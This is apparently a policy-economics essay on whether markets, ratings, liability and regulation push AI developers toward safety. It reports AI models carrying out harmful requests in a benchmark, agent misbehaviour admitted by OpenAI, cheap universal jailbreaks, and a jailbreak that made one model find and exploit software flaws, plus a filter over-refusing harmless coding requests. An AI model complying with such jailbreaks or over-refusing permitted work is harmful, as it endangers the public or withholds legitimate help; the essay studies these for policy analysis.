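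Competition reduces disclosure in two other models. In *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction*, competing firms reveal less than a monopolist would. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) find that two firms disclose more if they form a cartel, because a cartel keeps all the benefit of disclosing.

Disclosure can instead raise prices when it reveals a difference in quality. In *Information Provision Under Vertical Differentiation*, a public ranking of two products weakens price competition, and even the low-quality firm can charge more. AI developers' scores differ enough on many safety tests that a trusted ranking might have this effect. The lowest-ranked developer would then have little reason to fear the ranking or try to move up.

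All this assumes that buyers want the quality in question. *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition* (2011) finds that when buyers will pay only a little more for quality, two competing firms both stay silent even if disclosing costs almost nothing. Most customers would probably pay only a little more for jailbreak robustness.

### What happened when other industries published scores

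*Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) studied American health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that limit which doctors their members can see. From 1991, an independent agency inspected any HMO that applied. The fee was $10,000, and preparing for the inspection cost another $20,000 to $90,000. By the end of 1998, only 36% had applied. HMOs could also submit standard statistics on care to the agency for free, but only about 30% let it publish theirs.

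HMOs in the most competitive areas were the first to disclose their quality. By 1998, however, a smaller proportion of HMOs disclosed in areas with more HMOs. Jin concludes that HMOs disclosed to stand out, which works less well once several rivals have disclosed too. The result looks like a split, with some firms competing on proven quality and others not disclosing.

HMOs could also stop disclosing after a bad result. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues, 2002) followed 329 HMOs that published their scores in 1997. The next year 161 of them withdrew. The odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high for the worst-scoring third as for the best-scoring third. The same comparison among HMOs that published in 1998 gave a ratio of 5.7. Just over half of those that withdrew still sent the agency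 their scores but refused to let it publish them, so the cost of collecting data does not explain most of the withdrawals. When the worst firms drop out, the average published score rises and the published spread shrinks, even if no firm's score has changed.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known success for public scores. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began to issue grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows. Some cities in the county made display compulsory at once, while others left it voluntary for months. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) estimates that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hygiene improved almost as much where display was voluntary, as unraveling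 would predict, but those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) dispute this finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointing to a large salmonella outbreak that hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Admissions fell as the outbreak faded, and applying the original method to nearby counties that never changed their grading produces the same "effect". In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by a decline relative to the rest of California, but accept that it is not statistically significant against the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The exchange did not overturn the findings on inspection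 scores and revenue, so the evidence that grades changed restaurants' behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they reduced illness.

Firms may also improve only what the score covers. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) studied American nursing homes after the government began publishing report cards on them. Their scores improved on the reported aspects of care and got worse on the unreported ones. The homes did not cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they moved effort from unreported care to reported care.

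An AI developer could likewise raise its score on Artificial Analysis's Safety Index while neglecting harms the index doesn't yet cover. Artificial Analysis has left several for future versions, including non-consensual sexual images, the failure that made Grok notorious, and sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

### Who pays the raters

Outside raters can test products that firms would rather not discuss, but they have interests of their own. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed why a rater with no competitors may reveal very little. In the earlier example, firms have qualities from 0 to 100. If they pay the rater and it publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25. Only firms above 50 pay, so it earns an average of 12.5 across all firms. If it instead gives every paying firm the same certificate, it can charge up to 50, as long as buyers assume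 that a product without a certificate is worthless. Every firm then pays, so buyers can't use the certificate to tell firms apart.

Competition can force raters to reveal more, because a good firm will prefer a rater that proves the firm is good. But when firms choose their rater, they may also prefer a lenient one. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that as the agency Fitch gained a larger share of the ratings market, its older rivals, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

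Firms can mislead buyers even when several raters are all honest, by choosing which results to advertise. Suppose a product deserves 70 and each of two raters is equally likely to give it 65 or 75. A firm that advertises only the better result will show 72.5 on average. Dranove and Jin describe how this kind of ratings shopping biases published ratings even when every rating is fair.

AI developers have less control over their ratings than bond issuers do, since anyone can buy access to a released model and attack it. FAR.AI and Gray Swan don't need a developer's permission to publish a bad result. But outsiders can test a model before release only if the developer gives them access. The Future of Life Institute says that payment from the developer limits the independence of some of this testing, and names Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that offer payment.

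The newer public ratings also have ties to the industry. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of AI risks that it wrote with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which develop models. Industry partners also helped identify which harms to test first. This gives companies some influence over what counts as safety, though it doesn't mean the scores are biased. The institute's reviewers are volunteers, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its biases are more likely to be against the industry.

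### Which AI developers disclose

Unraveling has not happened in AI. Five of the nine companies in the institute's Summer 2026 index have published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will handle severe risks. Two have published a whistleblower policy. Only Anthropic publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a description of how the models should behave.

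Three of the four companies without a framework are Chinese. The institute suggests this may partly be because Chinese regulation relies more on government rules and technical standards than on voluntary promises. That explanation does not apply to the fourth company, Mistral, which is French.

The institute also sends companies a survey of 35 questions, which takes little effort to answer compared with training a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it in 2026, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The five that answered received the five highest grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4, they averaged 1.83 and the others averaged 0.58. This looks like partial unraveling, but the survey itself affects the grades, because answering it counts as one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers evidence they might not find elsewhere.

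xAI had answered every earlier survey. It stopped after getting a D in the Winter 2025 index, much as low-scoring HMOs stopped publishing, and its grade then fell to an F. Some of that fall may reflect its silence, although the reviewers also criticised it for the scandal over Grok's images. One company's withdrawal is thin evidence of a pattern. In the winter, Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, also counted five respondents, so at least one of the companies that answered in 2026 must have been silent the time before.

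### Whether a bad score changes anything

The Future of Life Institute hopes that its grades will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Clear cases of a developer strengthening its safeguards because of a poor score are hard to find. The most promising case is Meta, which also had a D in winter and then moved up the ranking. It published a more detailed framework and did more internal and external testing. But the institute links the wave of new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, and its reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude changed after a change of leadership. Meta may therefore have improved for reasons unrelated to its grade.

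The timing of other changes is also inconclusive. Google's Gemini 4 models did fairly well on Gray Swan's tests in December 2026, five months after FAR.AI had found Gemini 3.1 Pro cheap to jailbreak. Google may have reacted to the July result or may already have been working on the problem. xAI also did badly in July, yet Grok refused hazardous biology questions less often in the autumn. The top four companies in the index weakened their pledges to pause development even though the institute grades them on such commitments.

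Whether a rating improves the worst firms or rewards the best may depend on what it makes conspicuous. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco with the review site Yelp. Showing hygiene scores on the site reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A warning shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one warning became less likely to receive another. Star ratings for nursing homes, by contrast, let the best homes raise their prices by 3.0% to 7.2% more than the lowest-rated homes, according to *Quality Reporting and Private Prices* (2014).

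FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards comes closest to the restaurant warning, because it identifies models that fail against known attacks. A single low standard gives developers with weaker safeguards an achievable target but gives Anthropic and OpenAI no reason to exceed it. A ranking rewards the leaders for staying ahead, and could widen the gap if lower-ranked developers decide they can't catch up.

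The restaurant warning worked because diners did not want food poisoning. Few ordinary customers will avoid a model because it has a low score for jailbreak robustness, and attackers can use the score to choose which model to try first. The score is more likely to help if a large customer or a regulator refuses to accept models that fail.

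## What AI buyers know about safety and pay for

In the models above, a safer developer gains customers only if enough buyers know its model is safer, value the difference and are willing to switch. Consumers say they would pay for privacy, although most don't know what their provider does with their conversations. There is much less evidence on whether buyers value protection against misuse, and some of it suggests they prefer weaker safeguards.

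### Whom consumers trust

Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Among those who ranked both assistants in a pair for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, 66% put Claude above Gemini, and 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. The three assistants' developers are in the same order in the Future of Life Institute's grades for company practice.

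The order is reversed among people who know an assistant but don't use it. In this group, 60% put Gemini among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. Google and OpenAI probably benefit from being famous. Even if Anthropic has a reputation for caution, most of these non-users don't put Claude in their top three.

Among Claude's users, 76% rank it in their top three for trust, compared with 41% of non-users, a gap of 35 percentage points. For ChatGPT, the figures are about 78% and 54%, a gap of 24 points. The two assistants' users trust them about equally, and Claude's gap is larger because of lower trust among non-users. Zou describes this trust as earned through use, but a single survey can't show whether using Claude makes people trust it or people who already trust it choose it. Users' trust is also poor evidence of jailbreak robustness, because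 ordinary use doesn't reveal it.

Trust has not led to a large market share for Claude either. It is the main assistant for 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. About a fifth of users had never heard of Claude.

### What consumers would pay for

Zou also ran a choice experiment to put a price on privacy. Each participant made six choices, each time picking one of two hypothetical subscription plans or neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Each extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan, while a promise of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it. The promise was therefore worth an estimated $11.20 a month to participants. Avoiding sponsored answers was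 worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97.

The value of avoiding human review was $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive. This supports the assumption that buyers differ in how much they would pay for quality, at least when it protects them.

People often say they would pay for things they don't buy. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on what they type. In the two-developer model's terms, the benefit v of a no-training policy is $2.97 a month, and the share L who know about it is roughly 40%. If the people who know about the policy value it as much as everyone else does, the average benefit that buyers see is about $1.19 a month.

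A training policy is also easy to understand. Jailbreak robustness is much harder to judge, so probably far fewer than 40% of consumers know how their assistant compares.

Privacy is the promise that consumers value most, but it could make misuse harder to stop. A developer that lets nobody read conversations has fewer ways to investigate a customer who seems to be planning an attack. Competition for privacy-minded customers might therefore protect buyers better while putting everyone else at more risk.

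Other choice experiments also focus on the buyer. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) asked 1,989 Americans about AI for five purposes, from administrative help to romance. Privacy affected how much people wanted the product, but the mode of interaction did not. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) asked people whether they would give access to their chatbot conversations in return for a $200 premium subscription. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, an experiment registered by Lee and Yang (2026), varies provider type, performance, access and price. None of these experiments measures consumers' willingness to pay for resistance to misuse.

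People's reactions to answers show more about demand for ability. Caoui (2025) estimated consumers' tastes from votes between pairs of AI responses. Models that people rated highly also tended to do better on benchmarks, handle longer inputs and reason better. Tastes differed mainly over style, such as length, tone and formatting. If customers stay with a developer because they like how its model writes, developers compete less on price, and a less safe developer has less reason to stay behind on safety.

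### How businesses choose a model

Businesses and programmers leave better records than consumers do. Many of them use OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software to hundreds of models through a single interface. It publishes each model's usage in tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked three model releases in early 2025. In each case, use of the new model jumped and then levelled off within weeks. The new customers did not necessarily come from rival developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, while use of competing models barely changed.

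Claude 3.7 Sonnet also continued to be used more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 per million input tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). Google limited access to its model for part of that time, which explains some of the difference. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had strengths that benchmarks miss, a better brand, or closer integration with coding tools. Safety could be part of the brand, but the usage figures don't separate its effect from those of the other factors.

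The same data show that popular apps draw on several developers' models. This doesn't mean that switching is easy, because an app has many users and each may stick to one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) looked at whole firms on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Slightly more than half used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to one. These figures are also weak evidence about switching between developers, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI.

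Over longer periods, OpenRouter's customers often switch models. Demirer and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025, and that none of the ten most popular models in December had been available in February. But developers of closed models seldom changed their prices. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight models.

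Closed AI developers compete mostly by releasing better models at similar prices, whereas firms in the standard model of visible quality change prices more easily than products. The threat of a price war should therefore do less than in that model to stop a developer from improving a quality that customers can see.

### How much price matters

Estimates of how strongly customers respond to price vary widely. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Most of the researchers work at OpenRouter, and the others work at the investment firm a16z. They conclude that customers will pay more for quality, but they compared different models, and better models usually cost more. Customers may respond strongly to price and still use an expensive model because it is better.

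Demirer and colleagues deal with this by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Among these companies, a 1% lower price goes with 1.11% more use, compared with 0.55% when they ignore which model each company hosts.

Even that response to price is surprisingly weak for hosts that offer the same model. A company whose customers always responded so weakly would make the most profit by charging about ten times its unit cost. Such a markup is hard to believe in a market where more than 20 companies host some of the models, so customers probably respond more strongly over months than from one day to the next. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, which makes their own sensitivity to price harder to measure.

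These estimates give some reason to doubt that small price differences immediately cause a lot of business to switch sellers. They don't show what a developer would lose by charging extra for safety, because the hosts all run the same model and their customers are not choosing between a safe model and a cheap one.

Records of use also leave out conditions that customers set before buying. A bank might reject every model that fails its security tests and then pick the cheapest one that passes. Its choice would look like a decision about price, although a safety requirement had already ruled out some developers. Contracts and procurement rules are therefore better evidence of business demand for safety than the number of tokens sold.

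### Whether safer models cost more

In *Lumen-bench* (2026), Bonás, Laitz and colleagues compared the prices of 30 AI models with their behaviour. They gave the models access to office software and made 108 plainly wrong requests, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. They tested these requests in five languages, with and without social pressure, and an AI judge decided whether the model had carried out the harmful action.

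| Price per million tokens | Models | Median rate of harmful action | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 0.39% to 27.55% |
| $0.32 to $0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 0.08% to 42.28% |
| $1.14 to $2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 0.05% to 45.99% |
| Above $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0% to 1.50% |

The most expensive models behaved best, and none of them did very badly. Among the rest, behavior did not steadily improve with price, and the cheapest group had a lower median level of harmful action than the two groups above it. Across all 30 models, the rank correlation between price and harmful action was −0.38, where −1 would mean that a more expensive model was always safer and 0 would mean no relationship.

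Even a strong correlation between price and safety would not show that buyers pay for safety. Expensive models are usually more capable, so customers may be paying for capability and getting the good behaviour with it. Expensive models also tend to be closed. Five of the six models in the top price group are closed, while all nine in the cheapest group are open-weight. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, for reasons that could include brand, privacy and customer support.

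Safety also varies with a model's age. Alibaba's four Qwen3 models carried out between 15% and 46% of the harmful requests, while its four newer Qwen3.5 models carried out between 0.25% and 2.5%. The smallest of the newer models was cheaper than all four older ones, so customers did not have to pay more for the improvement.

Customers can also get some of this safety themselves at almost no cost. When the researchers added a short instruction to refuse unethical requests, harmful actions fell from 13.64% to 2.76% of trials. A company that wants its assistant to obey the law can add a similar instruction, so it would pay less for a model that behaves well without one.

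Good behaviour on these requests also does not imply jailbreak robustness. Gemini 3.1 Pro took no harmful action in any of its 6,480 trials, yet FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for the model for $278. Bonás and colleagues wrote their requests as ordinary office work and did not try to bypass safeguards with technical tricks.

A better test would compare models that differ in safety but are otherwise alike. Demirer and colleagues explain about 60% of the variation in model prices using ability, openness, age, input length, reasoning and developer. They do not measure safety, so any premium for it would be attributed to the developer's brand or some other feature. Their ability scores come from Artificial Analysis, which now also publishes a Safety Index, so safety scores could be added to the same calculation. Measuring how usage changes when a developer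 changes its filters but not its price would be even more convincing.

### Demand for weaker safeguards

Some customers want a model that refuses less. Roleplay and storytelling make up more than half of the use of open-weight models on OpenRouter, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. OpenRouter's classifier labels about 15% of all roleplay traffic as adult content. If the share is similar for open-weight models, adult roleplay makes up roughly 8% of their use.

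Customers also use different developers for different things. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often account for more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's traffic, while programming and technology account for over 80% of Anthropic's. Looser rules might attract roleplay and entertainment users to DeepSeek, but so might its lower price, since long stories use a lot of tokens. One of DeepSeek's popular models cost about $0.39 per million tokens, compared with $1.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.

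Among closed models, Grok is the clearest case of a product that attracts users by having fewer restrictions. *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator*, an opinion piece from The Decision Lab, argues that xAI appears to use unfiltered chat to set its product apart. Sexual content made up most of Grok's traffic by June 2026. The assumption of vertical differentiation therefore fails for such content.

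A developer can sell adult content without helping anyone build a weapon. Grok is permissive about sex, yet it refused about 80% of SecureBio's hazardous biology questions in November. Demand for adult content therefore can't by itself explain why Grok was so easy to jailbreak in other fields. A more direct commercial reason to weaken those safeguards is to avoid refusing harmless requests.

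## When customers, courts or regulators make developers pay

A travel agency that puts a chatbot on its website may not know how safe the underlying model is. But if the chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose goodwill or have to pay a fine. It then has a reason to make the chatbot safer, and to pay its AI provider more for a model that causes fewer accidents. Harm that no buyer could foresee can therefore affect the developer's income, even if nobody sues or blames the developer.

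### A provider and its business customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety this mechanism produces. One provider sells a model to several competing firms, and only the firms pay for accidents. The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
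3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add, for example by training the model further on its own data.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, and prices adjust until everything sells.

Because safety work has diminishing returns, each firm adds more until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of accident costs. That point is the firm's target for total safety. If the target is 92 and the provider's work counts for 60, each firm adds 32. If the provider then improves its work to 70, each firm adds only 22 and the total stays at 92. The provider can raise the total only if its own work exceeds 92.

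The table shows how the target changes with competition. It uses Tsoy's formulas, assumes that doubling safety work halves accident costs, and sets the target to 100 for firms whose products are unrelated.

| Similarity of products (0 to 1) | Two firms: target they choose | Two firms: best for joint profit | Five firms: target they choose | Five firms: best for joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
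| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 94 | 87 | 82 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 74 | 74 | 42 |
| 0.99 | 94 | 67 | 74 | 34 |

As products become more alike, each firm sells less, so it has fewer accidents to prevent. But a firm can also take more business from its rivals by lowering its accident costs. The first effect outweighs the second until products are close substitutes, so the safety target falls and then rises slightly.

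The firms aim for more safety than would maximise their joint profit, because some of what a firm gains from a safer chatbot comes at its rivals' expense. With five firms and a similarity above about 0.59, they also aim for more safety than would be best for firms and consumers together. But that comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so it is a poor argument for less safety.

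The provider may spend too little on improvements. Suppose an improvement would cost it $6 million and save each of ten customers $1 million. If bargaining over a flat fee gives the provider half of each customer's gain, it would earn only $5 million from the improvement and so wouldn't make it, even though the total savings would be $10 million. Fees per token give the provider even less reason to invest, because they raise a customer's cost of each sale. The customer then loses business to rivals and will agree only to a smaller fee.

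Each additional customer firm makes the provider's safety work more valuable, because one improvement serves them all. With enough customers, the provider does so much safety work that the firms do none of their own. Adding firms therefore lowers total safety while it depends on the firms' own target, and raises it once it depends on the provider's spending.

The model has only one provider, so it can predict the level of safety but not how much it differs between developers. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers, in which competition lowers fees and leaves safety unchanged, but those providers are all equally good at making models safe. The analysis also excludes catastrophes. A travel agency that bears the losses from its chatbot's bad advice wouldn't cover the damage if the same model helped a stranger attack a hospital.

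### When a weak rule backfires

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level has no effect if it is below the firms' own target. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that such a minimum can make the product less safe.

In one model, a developer builds an AI system and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. In the basic example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

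Suppose a law requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to a minimum of 0.4, below its current level of 0.5. If the developer stops spending on safety, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 itself. The developer's profit from safety then rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, so it stops spending, and safety falls to 0.4. The same thing happens with any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer, but the specialist may have to supply all of that safety.

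A rule that covers both companies can do much better. If the law requires the developer to supply at least 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles, and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to promise this much safety, but without the law neither could trust the other to deliver it.

The two models give different results for weak rules because they rest on different assumptions about the developer's customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds 0.25 regardless of what the developer does. If the developer cuts safety, the finished product gets worse and the developer loses revenue, unless a law makes the specialist fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, the customer firms fill the gap up to their target even without a law, so a weak law gives the developer no new opportunity to cut safety. Tsoy also points to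 the lack of competition and bargaining in Laufer and colleagues' model, but they found that the problem remained when the two companies could negotiate their revenue shares.

Real customers probably include both kinds. A bank that keeps testing until errors are rare enough behaves like Tsoy's firms, while a company that adds the same safety instruction to every model it buys is closer to Laufer and colleagues' specialist. A weak rule that covers only the companies using AI is therefore riskier than one that also covers developers.

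### A floor under quality

A minimum quality standard for developers affects the safety gap between them directly. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, showed that such a standard can raise the quality of the better product as well as the worse one. When the weaker firm improves to meet the standard, the two products become more alike and the firms compete harder on price. The leader then improves its product to restore some of the difference.

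The table adds a standard of 0.08 to the earlier example of price competition with fixed quality costs.

| | No standard | Standard of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Better product's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| Worse product's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| Range | 0.205 | 0.180 |
| Ratio | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Better product's price | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Buyers served | 79% | 81% |
| Better firm's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0190 |
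| Worse firm's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |

Both firms improve and the gap between them narrows, though the leader's quality rises by less than 3%. A standard above about 0.096 would make the weaker firm unprofitable. If that firm left, the other would become a monopolist, offer a quality of 0.25 and serve only half the buyers.

Ronnen argues that the case for a standard is stronger when quality also benefits people other than the buyer, as it does with safety products. But the leader improves only because buyers will pay for the difference. If they won't pay for jailbreak robustness, a developer interested only in profit would do no more than the standard requires. The standard would still help by making the least protected models harder to misuse.

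The result has other limits. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) finds that a mild standard makes society worse off when firms compete on quantity. *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* (McCannon) finds that a standard can lower the leader's expected quality when innovation is uncertain.

Verifying safety is probably the biggest difficulty for AI. Chen and Serfes (2012), in *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*, study a regulator that measures quality with random error and fines firms in proportion to how far their measured quality falls below the standard. They find that a lenient standard still narrows the quality gap between firms, but tightening an already strict standard can widen it.

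A firm far below the standard is almost certain to pay a fine whether or not it improves, so raising the standard hardly changes what it gains by improving. A firm near the standard might pass or fail, so a higher standard gives it much more reason to improve. If that firm is already the leader, it pulls further ahead. Chen and Serfes cite evidence that a third of California's nursing homes still broke minimum staffing rules three years after the rules took effect, and that the homes closest to the standard improved most.

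Jailbreak tests contain errors too, and a developer can change its filters the day after an inspection. A modest standard that regulators can check reliably, perhaps like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, is therefore more likely to narrow the gap than an ambitious one that they can't. Voluntary certification is less suited to narrowing it. Buehler and Schuett find in *Certification and minimum quality standards* that certification may make products more different from one another when some buyers can't judge quality.

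### Lawsuits and insurance

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen other cases.

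California followed on 16 November, when its attorney general accused OpenAI of endangering the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he also called the company a "public nuisance" in the suit. A nuisance claim concerns harm to the public, so it could cover dangers to people who never used ChatGPT. Claims about deceptive advertising are less suited to those dangers, and a developer can reduce its exposure to advertising claims by promising less.

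The states have targeted OpenAI even though it scores near the top of most independent safety tests. It has by far the most users, so its products can harm more people and more people can complain. Poor safety also carries legal risks, and xAI faces large ones over Grok's sexual images. Still, lawsuits seem to correlate more closely with the number of users and visible victims than with jailbreak robustness.

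The complaints also draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about its agents' misbehaviour. Developers may conclude that publishing their failures gives plaintiffs evidence. If courts punish disclosure more than silence, liability could give developers more reason to improve safety while making it harder to judge.

Tsoy predicts no change in safety if a court or legislature only moves existing costs from business customers to the provider, because the provider passes those costs back through higher fees. New liability has more effect. It raises safety spending if that spending can prevent most accidents, but otherwise it may mostly shrink the business and leave less to invest.

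Liability also gives developers less reason to be careful when they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A developer worth $1 trillion would have an expected loss of $1 billion, but a developer worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million. The smaller developer therefore has a hundredth of the financial incentive to prevent the harm. Threats of very large damages may therefore widen the safety gap between rich and poor developers.

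Insurance could reduce this problem if the law made every developer buy enough of it and insurers charged less for safer models. A developer would then pay for weak safeguards every year instead of only after a disaster. Insurers could also refuse to cover businesses that use a model with poor test results, which would reduce its developer's sales. But an insurer that charges all developers the same premium gives them no reason to improve, and one that excludes AI claims leaves a small developer's incentive as weak as before. Policies also cap payouts, so even under good terms, victims would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe.

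### Rules in Europe and the United States

Most risk management by AI developers was still voluntary in early 2026, but Bengio and colleagues reported that a few jurisdictions were starting to require some of it by law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It applies to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but the most powerful ones must still meet these requirements.

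California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model is exempt.

Neither law sets a minimum score on a jailbreak test, so Ronnen's result applies to them only loosely. Two companies could both publish a framework and follow it while their models differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. The laws probably do more to make company practices alike than to make models equally hard to misuse. That would fit the Future of Life Institute's view that legal deadlines prompted the recent frameworks, at least in part.

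### The Fable 5 suspension

The US government acted much more directly in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

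The reason for the order was a jailbreak, found by researchers at Amazon, that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

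Anthropic had lost access to its own market because of a weakness that ordinary customers would never have noticed. It fixed the weakness in less than three weeks, accepting that more harmless requests would be refused as a result. Government pressure can therefore quickly produce safety improvements that customers would not pay for.

But the pressure fell on a developer that was already ahead on safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the code. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, but if its tests were right, the government suspended a model with stronger safeguards than the ones it left on sale.

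Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases by frontier developers. Anthropic later called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. But a more capable model could reasonably be treated more strictly, since a serious jailbreak of it could do more damage.

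OpenAI was also affected. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. This suggests that the government was most concerned about the most capable American models. If such pressure continues, it will give Anthropic and OpenAI another reason to strengthen safeguards that are already better than most. That would improve safety but widen the differences between developers.

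### Open-weight and foreign developers

The order worked because Anthropic could switch off a model that ran on computers under its control. No developer can switch off copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so regulators would have to act before release or later pursue the companies that host and use the model.

Business customers can still put pressure on some open-weight developers. A travel agency, for example, has a reason to avoid a free model that it expects to cause more accidents than another, or to add more safety work itself. In Tsoy's analysis, a business that uses an open-weight model adds enough safety work to reach its own target but does not benefit from a provider that would have done more. An attacker who runs the model privately adds no safety work and faces no pressure from customers.

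Foreign developers are easier to regulate if they want to sell in the regulator's market. The EU can fine a Chinese or American company with European revenue, but it has little power over one that only posts a model online. A US order restricting an American model may lead some foreign customers to switch to a Chinese model with weaker safeguards.

Strict rules can help a country's own firms. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009) study goods such as fruit, where buyers can't judge quality or identify the producer. If buyers know which country the goods come from and only one country sets a minimum standard for its exports, that country's firms earn more and firms in unregulated countries earn less. A trusted national standard might also help AI developers sell to foreign banks or hospitals that want reliable models. The sales benefit would be smaller for jailbreak robustness, which mostly protects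 people other than the buyer.

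## Safety when firms race to release first

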